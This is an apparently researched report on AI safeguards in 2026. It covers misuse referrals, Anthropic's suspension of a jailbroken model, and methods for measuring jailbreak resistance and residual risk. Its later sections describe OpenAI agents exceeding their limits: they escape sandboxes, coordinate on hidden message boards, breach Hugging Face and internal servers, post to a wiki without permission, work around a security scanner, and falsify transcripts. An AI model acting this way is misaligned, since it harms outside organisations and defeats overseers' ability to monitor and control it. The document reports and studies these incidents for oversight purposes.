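Pressure to refer more cases has grown. Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the company's failure to report a mass shooter in Canada (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September (The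 New York Times, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the shooter's account. A company that faces lawsuits over a missed referral has a strong incentive to lower its threshold for reporting users, and the people it wrongly reports are unlikely to have as much influence.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company gave no earlier figure and didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearinghouse in the first half of the year, roughly 300 times as many per month. A referral about planned violence requires someone to predict what a user will do, which isn't necessary for images of child abuse because they are illegal in themselves.

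What happens after a report can depend heavily on other evidence. A Florida man described to ChatGPT his plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. She had kept screenshots of many threatening and harassing messages he had sent her, so the police didn't have to rely on his chats alone. They arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges in return for eight years' probation and no felony conviction, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a report by USA Today.

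In the other case, which is still in dispute, a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI told the FBI about conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. An officer in the Florida case also noted that the replies were missing. They could matter a great deal if, for instance, they showed that the user was writing fiction.

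OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Even with those figures, readers could learn little about mistakes unless OpenAI also found out how the police resolved each case.

### Repairing and withdrawing a model

Some alerts reveal a fault in the safeguards, and banning a user won't fix that. A developer can retrain the classifier, or it can take the model offline, as happened with Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch on 9 June 2026. (Developers have also paused training, mainly in response to problems with their own agents.)

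Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code that showed how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

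The government decided to restrict the models, but the restriction was much broader because Anthropic's access controls could not verify users' nationality. If they could have, American users could have kept access. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems also lost access to it.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. These results suggest that withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. However, Anthropic lost the most from the withdrawal, and the government had to act before anyone had compared the models.

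During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after almost three weeks without it.

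Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first of these, which would favour repairing the classifier while keeping the model available. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A shared scale could make responses more proportionate, but only if governments accept the scores. They may hesitate as long as the companies that assign the scores would lose money if a model were withdrawn.

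## How is protection against misuse measured?

A severity score describes a single jailbreak. It doesn't measure how much misuse a developer's safeguards prevent overall, and neither do most test results. A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the questions in the test, and the time an expert takes to find a jailbreak depends on the expert. To draw conclusions about harm from these results, the developer has to make assumptions about who will try to misuse the model, how long they will persist and how quickly the developer can repair a safeguard that fails.

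Developers used to argue that their models weren't capable enough to help much with a weapon. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on four companies, reports that all four now say their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. Their case for releasing those models therefore depends on the safeguards working.

### Scores on fixed examples

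The easiest way to test safeguards is to run them on a fixed collection of harmful requests or known jailbreaks and count the failures. OpenAI uses one version of this, regression testing, to check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing don't work on GPT-6 Astra.

*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports a similar test of three Claude models by the security firm 0DIN. Of the jailbreaks the firm already knew, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension of Fable 5 cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum. The fall probably reflects real progress, although 0DIN has an interest in promoting its scanner for such tests. But a developer can train a model against known jailbreaks without making it much harder to find new ones. A simple count also gives a jailbreak that produces rude language the same weight as one that produces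 a weapon design.

Attackers can also try again after a failure, which a test with one attempt per question doesn't measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that, according to developers' own figures, prompt injections succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it stops 93% of attempts even if about half of the attackers who make ten attempts succeed.

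Companies also test with different questions, so their scores are hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks and reporting both the results for each category of biological risk and the false positive rate on harmless prompts. Without the false positive rate, a classifier that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

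### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

A more demanding test gives skilled people time to find a new way past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run such tests for several leading developers. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

The report's best-known result comes from tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours to get past the second's, which required developing a new universal jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

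The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That fairly describes the two results, but AISI names neither system, so we can't assume they are versions of the same product. Each search time may also depend heavily on luck. If jailbreaks are found at random, a single search that took seven hours is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours.

The two tests measured how readily the model complied with requests it had been trained to refuse. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. It also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

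Results for biology are a poor guide to other kinds of misuse. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. According to AISI, such gaps can arise because developers often build extra monitoring for only one category, and because requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate users. The model answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

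More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company puts into its safeguards seems to matter much more.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research group FAR.AI measured protection in money instead of time. It tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. If FAR.AI measured that difference from the $14,000, the cheapest jailbreak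 cost less than $140.

FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 and 0DIN's 11 working jailbreaks from June can both be accurate, though each alone could give a very different impression of the model. A jailbreak can work on some requests without being universal, and Anthropic had trained a new classifier during the suspension.

Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure of protection, since AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated attack can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

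### A written case for safety

A test result is easier to interpret if the developer has said beforehand what the safeguards must achieve. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), AISI asks developers to start by stating this requirement, including which attackers it covers. They then list their safeguards, gather evidence that these work, and plan how to repeat the assessment as new jailbreaks appear. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement. AISI wants outsiders to produce some of the evidence or check it, and to review the final justification.

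These steps don't settle how many hours or failed attacks are enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work that out. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's safety case, co-written with several AISI researchers, is for an imaginary developer and contains no results from a real model.

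The developer in their example wants to show that its assistant doesn't raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above some threshold. The argument depends on three claims:

- The only way the assistant could raise the risk that far is by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The developer's tests give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, and it can correct a dangerous deployment within that month.
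- The safeguards stay in place, and keep working, for as long as people use the assistant.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts as serious if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

To measure the safeguards, experts write a set of requests that someone trying to misuse the model would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards). A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they got answered for a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards.

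The test runs nearly all the safeguards together, because a result for one layer can be misleading. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher shared examples meant to show a way past Fable 5's refusals, and Anthropic replied that the classifiers work separately from the model and were still running. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the examples, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A test of refusals alone would have counted the attack as a success.

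Clymer and colleagues leave account bans out of the main test because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time that getting a new account would take. A second red team estimates that time by trying to evade the identity checks.

### From hours of effort to risk

The next step is to estimate how many attackers the extra effort would discourage. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

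R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *D* the expected damage if one succeeds, *f(t)* the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates R once for a world with the guarded assistant and once for a world without any assistant. The difference, called uplift, is the risk that the assistant adds.

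Safeguards affect the result by making each stage of an attempt take longer:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, *Q* is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the total time they spend on evasion. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day. With an unguarded model, getting them takes 30 days and gives, say, a 5% chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same 5% chance after 90 days. If 60% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 90, the safeguards stop five-sixths of those who would otherwise have got that far, even though evasion was possible for all of them.

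In this model, if an attacker spends AISI's seven hours on a universal jailbreak that then works for all 60 requests, the safeguards add less than one working day to a month-long project, and hardly anyone would give up because of that. The improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours would make little difference to an attacker with an expert's skill, but it could make a large difference to novices if they need weeks for what an expert does in a day.

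Repairs can force an attacker to repeat the seven-hour search for a jailbreak many times. If the developer closed each jailbreak within a day, the attacker would get two answers from each and would have to find 30 of them. That would take 210 hours, or about 26 working days. The imaginary developer makes such repairs every 24 hours, but an attacker who knows one jailbreak can probably find a similar one faster than the first.

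FAR.AI's $14,000 is less than half of what a novice in the safety case can spend, so the result doesn't rule out that a novice could succeed, even against the two models that withstood every attack.

### An illustrative calculation of residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how strongly it depends on repair time. Suppose 200 people a year make a serious attempt to cause large-scale harm with a model. The safeguards stop 90% of them, and 5% of those who get past the safeguards succeed:

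200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1

The developer should expect one success a year. If a published jailbreak lets 80% of attackers get past the safeguards for one month, instead of 10%, the expected total for the year rises to about 1.6, with about 0.67 from that month and 0.92 from the other eleven.

| Time until the developer repairs the safeguard | Expected successes in the year |
|---|---|
| No published jailbreak | 1.00 |
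| One day | 1.02 |
| One week | 1.13 |
| One month | 1.58 |
| Three months | 2.75 |

The measure should include repair time, because a developer who reported only that its safeguards stop 90% of attackers would leave out the difference between the first row and the last. In this example, cutting repair time from a month to a week helps about as much as halving the share of attackers who get through in ordinary months. Halving that share while repair still takes a month would bring the total to 1.13.

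Repair time starts when attackers can first use the jailbreak. If they share it privately for three weeks before the developer learns of it, and the developer takes another week to repair it, the repair belongs in the one-month row.

The totals also include people who would have succeeded without the model. If 1% of attempts would succeed with other tools alone, the model raises the chance of success by four percentage points instead of five for each attacker who gets past the safeguards, and the uplift in a year without a published jailbreak is 0.8 successes instead of one.

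In this simple version, a jailbreak has its full effect at once. Clymer and colleagues instead simulate attempts that last weeks or months, so risk rises gradually as people who were stuck start to make progress. With their example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer who can respond within one month would be fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and they also chose the settings behind the three-month figure for illustration.

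### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. Some assumptions are easier to make cautious than others.

The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse. That seems doubtful, because an easy method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the number of attempts in the calculation above doubled during the bad month, the expected total for the year would rise from 1.58 to 2.25. A developer could allow for this by assuming a large increase, but it has little basis for choosing how large.

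The case also covers only novices. A well-funded group, such as the 2025 group that Anthropic believes was state-sponsored, has more money and skill than the novices in the model. The developer has to show separately that its assistant wouldn't help such groups enough to matter. In the example, the evidence is expert judgement about capability test results.

Clymer and colleagues point out that a month would be far too long to respond if a universal jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within a few days, and they leave fast attacks as an open question. They also find the case hard to make where there are many routes to harm, because no set of test requests can represent them all. Both problems seem more serious for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, which usually require slow laboratory work.

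The calculation also uses a 5% chance of success, which experiments on people can help to estimate. In one AISI study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean about 54% of the AI group had. But a feasible protocol is only one step towards a weapon, and someone still has to guess how likely a novice is to complete the others.

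Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgment, including the estimates of the number of attempts and the damage, and the assessment of whether the test requests are realistic. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is probably more useful for comparing options, such as faster repairs and stricter classifiers, than for proving that the risk is below a particular number. Similarly, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

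### What bans and threat reports can't count

Bans and threat reports have one great advantage over these tests because they involve real attackers. They can show that a certain kind of misuse happens, which safeguards it got past, and how long the developer took to notice the cases it found. The number of confirmed cases is also a minimum for the number of attempts.

The number of attackers a developer bans is little more than a minimum count of those misusing its models, because nobody can count misuse that went undetected. A developer that bans 120 attackers in a year may have caught nearly all of 130 or only a tenth of 1,200. A rise in bans may only reflect better detection, as with Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Detection times have a similar bias because they leave out the cases that took longest, which the developer still hasn't found.

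SecurityWeek reports that after the claim about Fable 5's refusals, Anthropic reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is somewhat reassuring, especially if the review used methods that the live classifiers don't. But a jailbreak that makes a dangerous exchange look harmless may also evade a later search for dangerous-looking exchanges.

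A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by planting test cases. The Frontier Model Forum lists exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. Suppose testers attempt misuse 50 times through ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who review alerts, and the staff catch 30. That suggests a recall of 60%, so 120 bans of real attackers would imply about 200 attempts. The estimate depends on how closely the testers resemble real attackers. If the attackers who escape are more careful than the testers, the true number of attempts is higher.

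The absence of a disaster is also weaker evidence of protection than it seems. If misuse succeeds once a year on average, and the successes are independent, about 37% of years will have none. A developer would need three years without any to be reasonably confident that the average is below one, and by then it would have replaced both the model and its safeguards several times. Bengio and colleagues cite the speed of development as one reason evidence on how well safeguards work in practice is still lacking.

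### Are generous tests cautious enough?

Since developers can't count the misuse they miss, many try to test their safeguards more severely than real attackers would. Shah and colleagues suggest giving red-teamers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening their thresholds, and keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI had extensive non-public access when it tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including access to versions of the models trained to help without refusing.

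Clymer and colleagues give their red-teamers further advantages. The red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker has to get the answers the project needs. They earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and hold no shares in the company, so they don't profit if the result lets the company release the model. If people with all these advantages fail to get past the combined safeguards, a novice working alone would very probably fail too.

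This is a good argument for layered tests, and it also applies to AISI's results, where seven hours for an expert with the developer's help might correspond to weeks for an outsider. Red-teamers can't test everything, however. They can't legally buy stolen identities, for instance, so the safety case has to rely on expert judgement for that part. Tests can also be too cautious. If a test keeps predicting disasters that don't happen, a company may ignore it or restrict a model for no good reason.

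A more basic limit is that far fewer people test a model than use it. Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The team will find one only about 18% of the time, so the test will usually look reassuring. If 10,000 users then try, each with a 0.1% chance, at least one is almost certain to succeed. That person may have no interest in weapons but may post the method online out of pride, and novices who could never have found it can then copy it.

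Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, free to search social media and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would. Their hypothetical developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. These measures keep the estimate closer to what attackers can do, but they miss jailbreaks that are neither published nor sold.

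## How quickly were AI agents that exceeded their limits noticed and stopped in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly got past the sandboxes, network limits and permissions that should have contained them. Detection was then the main safeguard left. Red-teaming tests safeguards against people, so accidents like these are the best evidence of how well detection works on agents that go beyond what anyone asked of them.

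| What happened | When | Who noticed, and when | Response | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet | From 12 May, with internet access by 26 May | An internal team, around 26 May | Runs continued | August |
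| OpenAI agents posted on a German wiki | From May | The wiki's administrator; OpenAI staff, reportedly weeks before disclosure | The administrator deleted pages | Outside researchers on 4 September, OpenAI on 5 September |
| Incident involving OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI knew in August | OpenAI told the government | 10 September, to the government |
| OpenAI agents took over an internal server | 26 June | OpenAI's security tools, 27 June and 5 July | The evaluation continued after the first alert; OpenAI rebuilt the server after the second | August |
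| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI stopped the evaluation and later paused training | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | OpenAI's security tools, 19 July | OpenAI removed the agents' accounts and rebuilt the cluster | August |
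| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet | 20 September | OpenAI, apparently the same day | OpenAI stopped the run and paused training for 11 days | By 25 September |

The evidence is much better for some of these incidents than for others. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions only briefly that Anthropic's and Meta's models reached real organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's cases occurred in misconfigured tests going back to April, so at least three months passed between the first case and disclosure. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident after 12 weeks, at least ten days after OpenAI did.

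### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at developing exploits. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers and system prompts that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability. That left the sandbox, network limits and general security tools to contain the agents. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not use this monitoring on these evaluations, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

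OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes three earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the later incidents didn't know how significant this was.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on an internal server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

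On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders investigated an alert the next day and discovered the takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The repair kept agents off the internet for less than two days. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents had internet access again by 00:06 on 8 July. They had found a weakness that OpenAI didn't know about.

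Better detection would have changed little on 27 June, because the alert came within a day and responders correctly identified the source but misjudged how serious the incident was. In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Casar objects that the company let evaluations continue after each of the three signals. This is a little unfair, because the company's response of 5 July did interrupt the evaluations, but it restarted them without understanding why the agents were cooperating.

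The delay may also have made the agents more dangerous. OpenAI trained the attack's main model while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data they shouldn't have. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which reinforced it. If OpenAI had acted on the sighting in May, the model might have learned less of this behaviour.

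### Hugging Face noticed first

According to Hugging Face's own timeline, relayed by Dubach, the agents entered its live systems on 11 July and the company shut them out about two days later, on 13 July. The agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

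OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents after a 19 July alert about a separate incident. Agents in another evaluation were breaking into OpenAI's research systems, and a security tool detected unusual use of credentials. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

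OpenAI's tools therefore detected an intrusion into its own systems on the same day, but OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It might have taken longer if the agents had not also intruded into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Hugging Face could perhaps have made the connection instead, since its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

Safeguards against misuse slowed Hugging Face's investigation. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, commercial models' guardrails couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 events. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence.

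### An outside investigation

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the risks from agents used inside four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its assessment period ended on 16 March, before the incidents in the table began. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, work on its premises for six days.

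*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

So many agents took part that even occasional human checks of the evaluation would probably have revealed the problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 700 attackers made up about 2.3% of them, and someone who read 100 runs at random would have had roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one attacker. Fewer agents had joined before the attack began, so someone checking then would have needed to read more runs.

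Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records. If agents could falsify what a monitor reads, the monitor might miss the actions it is supposed to catch.

The investigators took no payment but accepted free computing credits. They acknowledge that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that OpenAI could redact what they published. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so most of the dates on which OpenAI says it noticed something rest on the company's own account.

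### Faster alerts and a rule for pausing

OpenAI's new monitoring system resembles the cascades that developers use against misuse. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions.

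For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the system covers all reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for successful work) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it covers every use of tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. Anthropic estimated roughly 1% for its misuse classifiers.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If the alert is of the most severe kind, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This should take about an hour in total, which would be fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that develops over 13 hours.

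The rule also addresses the mistake of 27 June. Responders already knew that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the evaluation if the alert had counted as severe. The rule still relies on people doing what the company expects. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdowns for cases where nobody responds.

OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour, so the test is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar kinds of incident.

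### Stopping the agents and pausing training

OpenAI took longer to shut down the models completely than to identify them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents were using for messages. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the main model's family, but OpenAI did not stop the last training and use of the main model until 25 July. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that staff had overlooked.

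That was ten days after the alert. A company that runs many experiments at once may not know where every copy of a model is running. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and stop evaluations across the company.

OpenAI also paused work that was not directly involved in the attack. It suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before restoring it. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

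A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the end of August, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

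OpenAI's first pause did not remove all the weaknesses. On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and suspended training of its most capable models.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause would have begun on 20 September. This suggests that OpenAI noticed the incident within a day. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean a much slower response, but that date is probably a misprint.

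During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before restarting and now bars internet access during frontier training.

It says the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether they could with more effort. Still, the exercise found in days what might otherwise have come to light through another incident.

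### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Earlier in the year, problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods had led OpenAI to pause internal use of it. One problem arose during a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The competition's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so, whereas earlier models had given up.

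OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other competitors had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited the model's method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. No harm came of this, but a stolen password or private data shared the same way could not have been taken back either.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and noted this in its comments. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so approving or blocking single actions wasn't enough.

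OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and assesses where it is leading. If the agent seems to be evading a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to check. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI tested the changes by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, although OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI rated every action they missed as low severity. That rating seems too low in at least one case, where the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command did no damage because it timed out.

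OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and on 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. On the same day, its responders linked agents in its evaluations to the Hugging Face attack. The finding of no serious circumvention applied only to the part of the company's work that this monitor covered.

### Incidents that nobody at the company reported

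Outsiders found several of the other known incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

AI agents that had permission to read the internet but not to write to it kept posting pages to a German wiki after its administrator began deleting them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

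In Fortune, Nolan (2026) cites a Reuters report that unnamed OpenAI employees had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, and promised rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Within days, independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* notes that this wasn't hacking, although the agents did get around their restrictions.

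These agents left public traces, but outsiders would be much less likely to discover an agent that read private files and posted nothing. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and asks for a complete list.

By late October, OpenAI's review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The table covers only a handful of these cases. As with misuse, an average detection time based on the known cases would be misleading.

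Even the company's review can only examine activity that the company recorded and can recognise as a problem. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring around 21 July, before OpenAI finished expanding the system. If incidents were spread evenly over that traffic, live monitoring would have missed 6% to 25% of them even if it made no mistakes. The true share could be higher, since the Hugging Face attack came from evaluations without chain-of-thought monitoring.

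### Faulty tests or faulty models?

The tests were partly to blame. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Many already had the answer they needed but believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not help them.

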